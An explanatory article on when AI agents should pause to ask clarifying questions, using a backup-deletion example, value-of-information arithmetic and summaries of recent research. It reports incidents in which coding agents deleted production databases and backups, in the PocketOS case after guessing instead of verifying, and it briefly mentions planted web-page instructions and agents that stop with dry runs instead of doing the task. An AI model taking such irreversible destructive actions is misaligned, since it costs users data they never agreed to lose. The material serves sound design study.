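# Clarifying questions that AI agents write for themselves: when to ask, what to ask, and what developers should decide

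## What a clarifying question is and what it protects against

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks to find out what its user wants or to learn facts that the user knows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Because an agent acts, a misunderstanding can do more harm than a bad answer in a chat window. For example, the agent may delete a file before anyone sees the mistake. Developers can lower that risk by building agents that stop and ask a person before acting on a doubtful reading of their instructions.

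Suppose an office manager tells an agent to "clear out the old backups so we have space". The agent can list the files in the shared folder with their sizes and dates, but the list doesn't show which files the manager considers old. She could mean older than a month or older than the last audit. The list also doesn't show whether a backup is the only remaining copy of something, or who else uses the folder. Accounting may keep its year-end archive there, for example. The manager left these details out partly because they seemed obvious to her and partly because she had never thought about them. Her task is underspecified, meaning that the instructions leave out something the right action depends on.

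An agent that guesses will probably pick a cutoff, say ninety days, delete everything older and report that it has freed 400 gigabytes. That may be what she wanted. But if the deleted files included the last copy of the 2023 accounts, the report would be the same, and nobody would notice the loss until they needed the accounts.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a very similar case in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that something close to this happened to a venture capitalist. He let an agent organise his wife's desktop and delete "temporary office files", and lost fifteen years of family photographs, which Apple's support staff later helped him restore.

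### How an agent stops, asks and carries on

The model inside an agent only produces text. The host application, which is the developers' software, runs the tools and shows the user the model's questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another service, and the host application runs it and returns the result, until the turn is complete. This loop can run without a person taking part. In the backups example, the model proposes a listing, gets back forty names, proposes a deletion and gets back confirmation that it ran.

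Developers often let an agent ask questions by giving it a tool for that too. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes one. The model calls the tool with one to four questions, each with two to four answers to choose from. The host application displays the questions and returns the user's choices, and the model continues the same task with the answers in its context. The agent can wait indefinitely for those answers, which matters if the question about the backups comes up late on a Friday. For long waits, the host application can shut the process down and resume it later from the saved session.

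The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services, uses the term "elicitation" for asking the user for specific information in the middle of an interaction.

An agent can pause to ask a question at any point, but asking early is often more useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes an agent that spends thirty actions on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at the second step would have saved that work. But an agent that asks before looking at anything may ask for something it could have found by itself. The agent with the backups should at least list the folder's contents before asking.

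### What a clarifying question is not

People often confuse clarifying questions with approval requests. An approval request is a request for permission to take one specific action. It usually comes from a rule in the host application, such as one requiring consent for every deletion. In Anthropic's sample code, the terminal prints the command and the user types y or n.

In the manager's case, the prompt shows a command that deletes thirty-one files from the backup folder. She asked the agent to remove the old backups, so she types y. She can't see from the prompt that the agent misunderstood her by taking "old" to mean more than ninety days old, or that the files include the accounting archive. Users can catch a misunderstanding at an approval prompt only if it is visible in the command. Many users hardly read the command at all. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users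 of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site with free data engineering courses, lost a live database in much this way, as he recounts in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a "state" file listing what exists. That file was missing from his new laptop, so Terraform began to create everything a second time. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove only the new duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. He also copied the real state file over from his old computer, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. The agent then suggested that a single "destroy" command would be quicker than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev agreed, thinking the command covered the duplicates.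 But the state file now described his production system, so the command deleted the database and the backups that Amazon's cloud service deletes with it. Amazon had kept a hidden copy and restored it. Grigorev blames himself and his set-up more than the agent, which seems fair, but although he approved the command, he had not meant to approve deleting production.

Clarifying questions and approval requests can overlap. In Anthropic's software, a user who rejects a command can say why, and the model may then change its approach, so a refused approval can carry the same information as an answered question. The difference is that the answer to an approval request settles whether one command runs, while the answer to a clarifying question changes the agent's understanding of the task and therefore every later command. Anthropic counts them separately in its usage data, where clarifying vague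 or incomplete requests made up 13% of the reasons Claude Code stopped and seeking approval made up 11%.

An agent can also stop without asking for anything. Ji and colleagues sort such endings into refusals, where the agent declines or aborts, and deferrals, where it only analyses, plans or reports a dry run. "I found 31 backups older than ninety days, 400 GB in total" is a deferral. It looks careful and does no harm, but it gives the manager nothing to answer and leaves the task neither done nor any clearer. In their tests, refusals made up at most 2.5% of runs in any configuration. Deferrals were common in some configurations, and their frequency depended a good deal on the host application. One small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own coding tool and in 10.5% inside a rival, OpenCode, where 25.7% of its runs ended in a deferral. Ji and colleagues suspect,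 but have not tested, that OpenAI's tool gives the model an explicit way to ask and OpenCode does not.

An agent can also state what it is assuming and go ahead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a paper on agents that write research reports, sorts responses to a vague request by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed the vagueness. For a research report, a stated assumption is often good enough, since a reader who meant something else can say so and get another draft. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) models an assistant that can learn from a correction after it acts as well as from a question beforehand. Relying on corrections works less well when the action can't be undone, since a correction won't help the manager much once the files are gone.

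### Who writes the question, and what decides the next one

Discussions of clarifying questions often conflate two design choices. The first is who writes the question. Developers write fixed questions before they know the task, whether the agent always asks them or asks them only in some cases. The model writes generated questions during the task, from its context. The second choice is whether the questioning is adaptive, meaning that each question depends on the situation and on earlier answers. Four common designs combine these choices in different ways.

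| Design | Who writes the words | What decides the next question | With the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Developers | Nothing; every user gets the same questions in the same order | "How many days of backups do you want to keep?" |
| Branching questionnaire | Developers | Earlier answers, along branches that the developers laid out | "Does anyone else use this folder?" and, after a yes, "Who?" |
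| Selection from a question bank | Developers | The model, which picks whichever stock question suits the situation | "Should files with no second copy stay?", out of some two hundred |
| Free generation | The model | The model, from the task, its findings and earlier answers | "I can't find another copy of accounts-2023.zip. Should it stay?" |

Whether questions are adaptive is separate from whether AI writes them. A telephone menu adapts to the caller but contains no model. When a model writes four questions at once, the fourth cannot depend on the user's answer to the first. People most often misclassify question banks, where the model chooses which prewritten questions to ask. The order is hard to predict, but developers have read every sentence that can reach a user.

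A single product can use several of these designs. Anthropic's question tool uses free generation, and developers cannot add their own questions to it. For forms and step-by-step wizards, where developers write the questions, Anthropic tells them to build a separate tool.

### The failure that questions address

OpenAI's *Model Spec* divides the risks from an assistant into three categories: the assistant may pursue the wrong objective, make a mistake in carrying out a task it understands, or do harm by correctly following a harmful instruction. OpenAI names clarifying questions as a remedy only for the first. In the backups example, if the agent knows exactly which files to delete but gets the path wrong, asking the manager would not have helped. If she wants the files gone because a court has asked for them, her instruction is already clear, and the harm comes from following it.

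OpenAI lists three possible causes of a wrong objective: misalignment, a misunderstood task, and deception by a third party, such as instructions hidden in a web page. Clarifying questions mainly protect against misunderstood tasks, where the agent would do the right thing if it knew what that was. They are a poor defence against the other two. An agent that mistakes a planted instruction for a real one has no doubt to raise, and a model that learned the wrong goal in training may never ask, or may ask and ignore the answer.

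Clarifying questions help more with some kinds of misunderstanding than others. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on underspecified tasks, estimates how results would change if agents received the information they asked for, though the agents did not actually receive it. Estimated task completion rose by 15.4 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by 8.0 points when background information was missing or ambiguous. When the gap was in a constraint, a limit on how the agent may do the task, completion changed by only 1.2 points and compliance with the constraints improved by 4.5 points. These estimates are a little discouraging for anyone who wants questions as a safeguard, because the manager's wish to "leave accounting's files alone" is a constraint, and the damage comes from getting it wrong.

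A clarifying question can prevent a misunderstanding only if the agent notices that information is missing and the person can supply it.

Noticing that information is missing is currently the weaker skill. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with information removed, reports that current agents lack robust mechanisms for recognising such gaps. Ji and colleagues tested agents on 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and wrote each instruction in 32 versions, from fully explicit to vague. Among the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% did the right thing and nothing more when the instruction named its target exactly, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase like "the old one" and several objects fitted. The logs show that agents picked a plausible candidate from what they could see and acted on it.

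The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they did not reliably ask more as the user's intention became vaguer, and the danger of the action made little difference. Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has something specific to ask about. An agent that can see three old branches can ask which one the user means, but a vague purpose offers no such list, and danger alone doesn't mean that a fact is missing. By that reasoning, an agent might well ask which folder the manager has in mind and never ask what she wants the space for. The models in these tests were small or are no longer recent, and the researchers had switched off all confirmation prompts, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026, though the pattern in what prompts a question may hold for longer.

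An agent that is confidently wrong has no doubt to prompt a clarifying question. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the production database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, reports that the resulting outage lasted thirty hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent later said it had guessed instead of verifying and had not understood how storage volumes behave across environments. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but if this one is roughly right, the agent would have had to doubt something it took for granted before it could ask about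 it.

The other condition concerns the person answering. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which questions people can answer, using software tasks and a simulated user, a second model that holds the missing information and replies to the agent. It reports that results often level off or get worse as the agent asks more questions, partly because unusable answers clutter the agent's context. Real users can also be sure of a wrong answer. If the agent had asked Grigorev whether the state file was safe to destroy, he would very likely have said yes, because he did not know that the file had changed. The agent had unpacked the new file itself, and a useful question would have had to start by telling him so.

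The same goes for the manager. If the agent asks her whether any of the forty files is the only copy, she may well say "I don't think so" and be wrong, when the agent could have searched the other drives for duplicates first. But searching the drives won't show whether accounting still needs its archive, and the manager can at least find out whom to ask.

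## Deciding whether to ask

When an agent finds a gap in its instructions, it can decide what to do in four steps. It lists the facts that the right action depends on, looks up the ones it can find, and estimates how likely a wrong guess is and how bad the consequences would be. Then it compares acting now, asking, and taking a reversible step. An agent that skips to the comparison will estimate the risk of a guess without having identified what it is guessing.

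### What the action depends on

A fact belongs on the list only if learning it could change what the agent does. The agent with the backups doesn't know who made them or why some are compressed, but neither fact affects which files it should delete. That choice depends on what the manager counts as old, whether a file is the only copy, and whether another department needs it.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) turned this test into a calculation. They built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and assigning staff, in which an operator knows facts that the agent's records lack. For each missing fact, a solver finds the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds, and works out how much that plan could still lose compared with the best one. If the same plan is best either way, the loss is zero and the question is pointless. In a task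 about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. The agent therefore gains nothing by asking about it, but could gain by asking about the price of maltose, which does change the recipe.

Current models are not good at judging which facts are worth asking about. Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the plan with similar facts that don't, such as an early return time for a different vehicle. Before submitting a plan, the models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't.

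The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. In one task, the agent plans shared rides, and the records omit a rule that no ride may last longer than 25 minutes. Learning only this rule doesn't change the plan, because the best plan already obeys it, but the rule does change the plan once the agent knows the day's other changes. So an agent should go through its list again after every answer.

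Once it has the list, the agent should look up whatever it can, such as which backups have duplicates. But records can be wrong. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, the records still list a worker for nursing checks whose certificate has lapsed. A lookup succeeds but returns a false answer, so the agent should allow for some chance of error even after looking something up.

### Comparing the options

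Suppose the agent has done all this and plans to delete everything older than ninety days. It estimates a 10% chance that it has misread the manager, and deleting files she needs would mean a loss of 1,000, in dollars or any other unit. The expected loss from deleting now is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100.

Asking her first costs 5 for the interruption. She may also answer wrongly, say 2% of the time, and if a wrong answer leads to the same loss, that adds 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Asking costs 25 altogether, so it beats deleting. The value of information here is the expected loss that her answer removes, 100 − 20 = 80, and asking pays because 80 is more than 5. In general, if p is the chance of a misreading, e the chance that the agent is still wrong after an answer, L the loss and c the cost of asking, the agent should prefer asking to acting when

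(p − e) × L > c

The agent can also move the files to a folder from which anyone can restore them. Suppose the move and the extra storage cost 8, and restoring the files after a mistake costs 20. With a 10% chance of needing to restore them, the expected cost is 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 10, which is lower than for either asking or deleting.

Now suppose the office's storage system keeps deleted files, so that having to undo a deletion means a loss of 20. The expected loss from deleting is then only 2. Even a perfect answer couldn't reduce the expected loss by more than that, and asking the question adds a loss of 5, so the agent should delete the files and report what it did.

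| Option | Deletion is permanent (loss 1,000) | Deletion is recoverable (loss 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0.10 × 1,000 = **100** | 0.10 × 20 = **2** |
| Ask, then delete | 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = **25** | 5 + 0.02 × 20 = **5.4** |
| Move to a recoverable folder | 8 + 0.10 × 20 = **10** | 8 + 0.10 × 20 = **10** |

The agent is equally unsure in both columns, and only the stakes differ. Asking is better than deleting when the chance of a misreading is above 2.5% if the deletion is permanent, or above 27% if it is recoverable. If a developer tells an agent to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure, that single threshold will be wrong for at least one of these situations. Information gain, which measures how many bits of uncertainty an answer removes, has the same limitation if an agent uses it alone, because it ignores the stakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information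 Gain* (2026) adds a second condition, that the answer should improve the agent's later use of its tools. In that paper's example, the agent asks after a tool call has failed. An agent that waited for a failure would never ask about the backups, because the deletion would succeed.

The figures can be rough. With the other numbers unchanged, asking is better than deleting permanently whenever the loss is above 62.5, so an estimate of 1,000 could be almost sixteen times too high and asking would still be the better choice.

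The recoverable folder depends on shakier assumptions. It has to be on another drive, or moving the files won't free the space the manager wanted. Someone also has to notice a mistake before anyone empties the folder, and accounting may not open its year-end archive until January. If q is the probability that nobody notices in time, the expected loss from moving the files is about 10 + 100q, which is lower than the loss from asking only while q is below 15%. The agent can do better by moving the files now and asking before it empties the folder, when the question is less urgent and the manager has had time to notice that a needed file is gone.

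Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form of the rule, which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s, and have a language model apply it. The model lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability. Write b for this set of probabilities and V(b) for the expected benefit of the best action the agent could take, given b. Each possible answer y to a question q would change the probabilities to a new set, b_y. The value of the question is the average benefit after an answer, minus the benefit of acting now:

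VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

A question's value is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user answered. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts without asking. The model supplies all the probabilities itself, including how likely the user is to give each answer.

Dong and colleagues compared this method with alternatives including asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, and never asking. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, choosing a flight and shopping online. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now well behind the best. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning. The agent also adjusted its questioning to the stakes. A correct diagnosis was worth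 ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, and the agent kept questioning the patient for several rounds after a confidence-based agent had stopped.

The method did worse when questions carried a larger penalty. At the highest penalty Dong and colleagues tried, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0, so the agent was asking questions that weren't worth the penalty. With accurate probabilities, the rule should, on average, do no worse than never asking, so the most likely cause is that the model's own estimates made the answers look more useful than they were. Dong and colleagues also used the same penalty for every question, though a real user probably gets less patient with each one, and they had the agent choose from prepared questions.

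### Estimating the chance of a misreading

Developers can supply rough figures for the loss from a misreading and the burden of asking. The model has to estimate the chance of a misreading in each case, and that estimate is the least reliable of the three.

The easiest way to estimate the chance of a misreading is to have the model state its confidence next to each action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compared GPT-5.1's stated confidence with how often it succeeded, using three prompts on five sets of tasks. Stated confidence exceeded the success rate in every combination, by an average of between 24 and 66 percentage points. Matsnev suggests that a model that has already settled on an action tends to justify it. In the backups example, an agent that put the chance of a misreading at 1% when it was really 10% would calculate that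 asking wasn't worthwhile and delete the files. Stated confidence can still help rank cases from safer to riskier. A developer who checks enough past cases can find out how often the agent is wrong when it states a confidence of 0.9, and use that measured rate in the calculation instead.

Another way is to run the model several times on the same request and see whether the results differ. Some versions compare meanings, so that "ninety days" and "about three months" count as agreement. Ten runs take ten times as much compute, at every step of a long task, and the results can mislead. If the model takes "old" to mean ninety days every time, all ten runs agree even if the manager meant something else. The runs may also disagree on a clear request because the job is difficult. A method called input clarification ensembling tries to separate ambiguity from difficulty. The model writes several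 more specific versions of the request, and the developers' software compares the results of each. If "older than a month" and "older than the last audit" lead to different deletions, the request is ambiguous. But the method can include the right reading only if the model thinks of it.

Matsnev proposes that the model report its doubt about the request separately from its doubt about which action to take. A shopping agent may be unsure because forty shirts look alike or because the customer never mentioned a colour, but only the missing colour calls for a question. At each step, the model first rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and explains the rating. It then chooses an action and states its confidence in that choice. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or more, the model must ask.

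To test this, Matsnev made half the tasks vague in a shopping benchmark and a text-based simulation of household chores. For instance, "put a clean mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". Five models each attempted 100 tasks per benchmark with each of three prompts. One prompt asked for a single confidence figure, another also kept earlier figures in the agent's context, and the third asked for the two separate ratings. An agent that asked about a vague task received the full instruction and continued.

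Matsnev scored the decisions with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of vague tasks it asked about. On the household tasks, the separate ratings averaged 0.68 across the five models, compared with 0.39 for a single confidence figure and 0.50 when the agent could see its earlier figures. On the shopping tasks, the averages were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21. Separating the two kinds of doubt therefore helps, but an agent that asks every time scores 0.67 if half the tasks are vague. The separate ratings only about matched that score on the household tasks and fell well short of it on the shopping tasks, where GPT-5.1 asked about roughly one vague request in ten.

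The ratings are hard to interpret. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked a question on about 48% of the vague requests when the threshold was 0.5 and on about 4% when it was 0.75. Because of this sensitivity, a developer can't treat a rating as a probability and multiply it by a loss.

The extra instructions may also make the agent worse at completing tasks. Average success over all the models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% with a single confidence figure to 27.0% with the separate ratings. A gap that small could be chance, since each model tried each task once. GPT-5.1's drop from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulated websites is less likely to be chance. In the failed runs, Matsnev found that the model reasoned at length about whether the request was vague and then gave little thought to the action. He concludes that model developers should train this judgement into their models, because a prompt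 can only add it afterwards.

### How late a question still helps

An agent also has to ask while the answer is still useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how quickly an answer loses its value. The researchers removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and prevented the agent from asking for it. They then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the agent normally needed with full instructions. They ran more than 6,000 trials with four models.

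The missing information could be the goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule to follow) or background context. The figures below show the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three tries on two benchmarks, one of short tool-using tasks and one of code repair.

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
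|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use: input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Tool use: constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Code repair: goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair: input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code repair: constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

In the tool-using tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit had gone (50% solved). Those tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "after 10%" means after the first action or two, and the agent has time for one quick lookup before it asks. The benefit of learning inputs declined more gradually. The constraint figures for tool use are little help in judging timing, because agents solved only 12% of those tasks even with full instructions. A third benchmark, of office work, was so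 hard that timing made little visible difference, and there were too few tasks with missing context to judge.

In the tool-using tasks, a very late answer about inputs lowered success from 33% to 25%. This matches the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The claim doesn't hold for code repair, where answers about goals, inputs and constraints all still helped 90% of the way through the task. Each figure is based on 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful.

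The researchers explain the pattern by the share of the agent's work that already depends on the missing fact. If that share is C(t) at time t, an answer then is worth at most its original value times 1 − C(t). Nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal. For example, one task asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". Without further guidance, the models produced JSON, a format for programs, but the user wanted CSV, a plain table. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came 90% of the way through, all three had already finished the file in the wrong format. By contrast, an input matters only to the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by exploring.

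When models could choose whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although the prompt had warned all three models that information might be missing.

When an action can't be undone, asking before it matters much more than how far through the task the agent asks. Listing the backup folder does no harm, so a question about accounting's archive is just as useful afterwards. It stays useful until the agent deletes the files, whether that is the third action or the three-hundredth, and is then worthless. Success rates on these benchmarks don't measure that kind of loss. The agent should ask about the goal right after a quick look round, and about anything relevant to a permanent step before taking that step.

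### Whether an agent can ever stop asking

So far the calculation has treated each decision separately, but an agent that manages an office's files for years will make thousands of them, and small risks add up. If each task carries a 0.1% chance of irreparable damage, the chance of at least one such accident in a thousand tasks is 63%. The agent should also ask less often in its third year than in its first week. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out mathematically when an agent can ask less and less often and still stay safe.

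In the paper's model, the agent faces a new situation in each of T rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm). The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the probabilities, because in real life people see only whether the disaster happened. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

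Plaut and colleagues also assume that lessons carry over between similar situations, which they call local generalisation. If the agent copies the mentor's action from one situation in another, the extra danger is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Under these assumptions alone, the agent can't safely ask less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls towards zero, its regret in the worst case approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. This means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions. In each region, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one region reveals nothing about the others. There are far more regions than questions, so the agent has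 to guess in most of them, and it guesses wrong a fixed share of the time. Each wrong guess adds a little danger, and over enough rounds a disaster becomes nearly certain.

The agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent has to know a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must not be so flexible that it could fit any combination of answers to any number of situations. Mathematicians measure this flexibility by the set's VC dimension or Littlestone dimension. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough even if an adversary chooses every situation. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations involve some randomness, so that an adversary can't choose them exactly.

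Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give a method by which both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. The agent mostly follows the policies that have agreed best with the mentor so far, and occasionally asks at random to keep its record of agreement up to date. It also asks before taking an action if its situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose that action. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites this work as proof that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe, but leaves out the more hopeful result that, under either condition, the agent can ask less and less often while its regret still goes to zero.

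The guaranteed decline can be extremely slow, though. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks roughly in proportion to T to the power −1/(4n + 2), where T is the number of rounds. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds when n is 1, and about four trillion times as many when n is 10. A real agent might do much better than this worst-case bound.

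The agent in the 2024 model aims only to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have work to do, in settings where an action can permanently close off some possibilities. Given a mentor, local generalisation and standard assumptions about what is learnable, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

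Both results measure the agent against its mentor, so if the manager would have deleted the accounting archive herself, an agent that has learned to match her perfectly will delete it too. The mentor's job is also simpler than answering a clarifying question, because the mentor shows the agent the right action for the case at hand. When the manager answers a question about her wishes, the agent still has to work out what follows from the answer.

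For people who build agents, the most useful idea in this work may be to have the agent ask when a situation is unlike those it has had help with, even if it is confident. That could catch some of the confident mistakes that a check of the agent's stated confidence would miss. An agent that has tidied the same folder every month could reasonably stop asking about it, then start asking again when it gets access to a new drive. But similarity is hard to measure. Two folders can have similar names, sizes and dates even though only one holds the last copy of the accounts.

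## Choosing what to ask and how to word it

An agent that has decided to ask still has to choose a question, and the first gap it noticed may not be the one that matters most. It can make the choice in six steps. It writes several candidate questions, predicts the possible answers to each, and checks which answers would change what it does. It then ranks the candidates that are left, drops those the user can't answer, and words the winner. For the backups, the working might look like this:

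| Candidate question | Possible answers | What would change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as old? | Over a month; before the last audit | Which files the agent deletes | Rank it |
| Does accounting still need its 2023 archive? | Yes; no; don't know | Whether that file stays | Rank it |
| Should the report be a table or a paragraph? | Either | Only the report | Rank it |
| Which program made these backups? | Any of several | Nothing | Drop it |
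| Are the copies on the old server intact? | The manager can't tell | Which duplicates the agent deletes | Check the server instead |

A language model can do most of this itself. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* weighs questions much as Dong and colleagues' method does, but the model also writes the candidate questions. To predict the answers, it assumes that one of its guesses about what the user wants is right and replies as that user would. In a test with simulated users on household tasks with unstated preferences, this method reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%. A model trained to ask questions reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

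Like input clarification ensembling, the method misses any interpretation the model doesn't generate, such as one in which accounting uses the folder. An agent may do better to start from its plan than from the request, by going through the files it is about to delete and working out what would make each deletion a mistake.

### Ranking by information or by value

Many methods rank questions by their information gain in bits. Write G for what the user wants and p(g) for the probability of each possibility. The uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

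H(G) = −Σ p(g) × log₂ p(g)

and the information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after an answer y:

IG(q) = H(G) − Σ p(y) × H(G | y)

Suppose the agent has no idea whether the manager wants a table or a paragraph. Both are equally likely, so her answer carries 1 bit of information, the most that the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry. If the agent guesses, it has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong format. Counting the harm from a wrong format as 1 unit, asking prevents an expected harm of 0.5. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that one of the backups is the only copy of some legal records. Asking about this yields only 0.29 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure of the answer. But deleting the only copy would do 1,000 units of harm, so asking prevents an expected harm of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

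The format question scores more than three times as high as the records question on information gain, but the records question scores a hundred times as high on value of information. At the interruption cost of 5 from the earlier example, the format question isn't worth asking. An agent must rank safety questions by value of information, because information gain favours questions whose possible answers are about equally likely, and most serious accidents are unlikely.

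The figure of 50 applies if the agent would otherwise delete the file and the manager answers correctly. If the agent could instead leave the file alone, and keeping an unneeded file wastes space worth 10, the expected loss from leaving it is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Asking then saves only 9.5, which is still nineteen times the value of the format question.

Information gain suits tasks where all mistakes are about equally bad. *CLAIM* (2026), a method for open-ended queries, has several language models answer a query before and after a simulated reply to each candidate question. It groups the answers by meaning and picks the question that most reduces their spread. This rule is sensible for a trivia question, but it would pick the question about the report format over the one about the legal records.

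The two measures can rank questions differently even when the stakes are ordinary. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking about the user's favourite airline may reveal a lot about the user without helping the agent choose. The agent can settle the choice by asking when the user needs to arrive.

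Huang and colleagues measure a question's value by running the agent several times with the question and several times without it, all from the same point in a task, and comparing the average scores. The comparison is fair because the agent may still ask its own questions later in the runs without it. A small second model learns to predict the difference in scores, and the agent gets a question to ask only when the predicted difference is positive. With a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the method had the best average score in all ten test settings, by up to 13.2 percentage points.

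Their measure also depends on the agent's skill. An agent that ignores an answer gains nothing by asking, and one that misuses the answer can end up worse off. But the measure reflects only what the score covers, so developers who want the agent to ask about accounting's archive have to use a score that falls sharply when the agent deletes the archive.

### Asking about side effects

Choosing which side effects to ask about was a problem before agents were built on language models. Zhang, Durfee and Singh treated it mathematically in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve moving a box or opening a door, and the user hasn't said whether any of these actions is acceptable.

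The robot knows it may change some things, such as its own position, and must not change others. It treats all other changes as forbidden until the user permits them. To decide what to ask about, it first plans as if the user had permitted all these uncertain changes. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the robot adds the carpet to its list. It then plans as if the carpet were forbidden. The best plan now moves a box and opens a door, so it adds those too. The robot keeps forbidding different combinations of listed things and planning again until it finds nothing new to add. One box and one outer door appear in none of these plans, so it never asks about them. Tang and colleagues later applied the same test to missing facts in planning tasks.

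The list may still be too long. Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt the user once, with a query about at most k things. For a query Q, let C be the set of things the user would in fact allow, and let u(Q, C) be the value of the best plan that changes only things the robot has asked about and the user has allowed. The regret of Q is the most that the robot could lose by not having asked a different query Q′:

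regret(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

The robot asks the query with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the agent with the backups has permission to delete some files and may ask about one more. Deleting an old server image would free another 300 GB, and deleting a mail archive another 80 GB. If the agent asks about the server image, the worst case is that the manager says no but would have allowed it to delete the mail archive, a regret of 80 GB. If it asks about the mail archive, the worst case is that she says no but would have allowed it to delete the server image, a regret of 300 GB. It therefore asks about the server image.

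This calculation needs no probabilities, which is an advantage because models estimate them badly. In the earlier calculations, the purpose of a question was to prevent damage that the agent might otherwise do. Zhang and colleagues' robot leaves unknown things alone, so it does no forbidden damage even if it asks nothing. Its questions only help it find a better plan, so a poorly chosen question wastes time but doesn't lead to the loss of an archive.

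In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random questions and with a faster method that builds the query greedily. All the methods did well when the robot could ask about nearly everything. Careful selection helped most when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask few questions, such as four questions for ten carpets.

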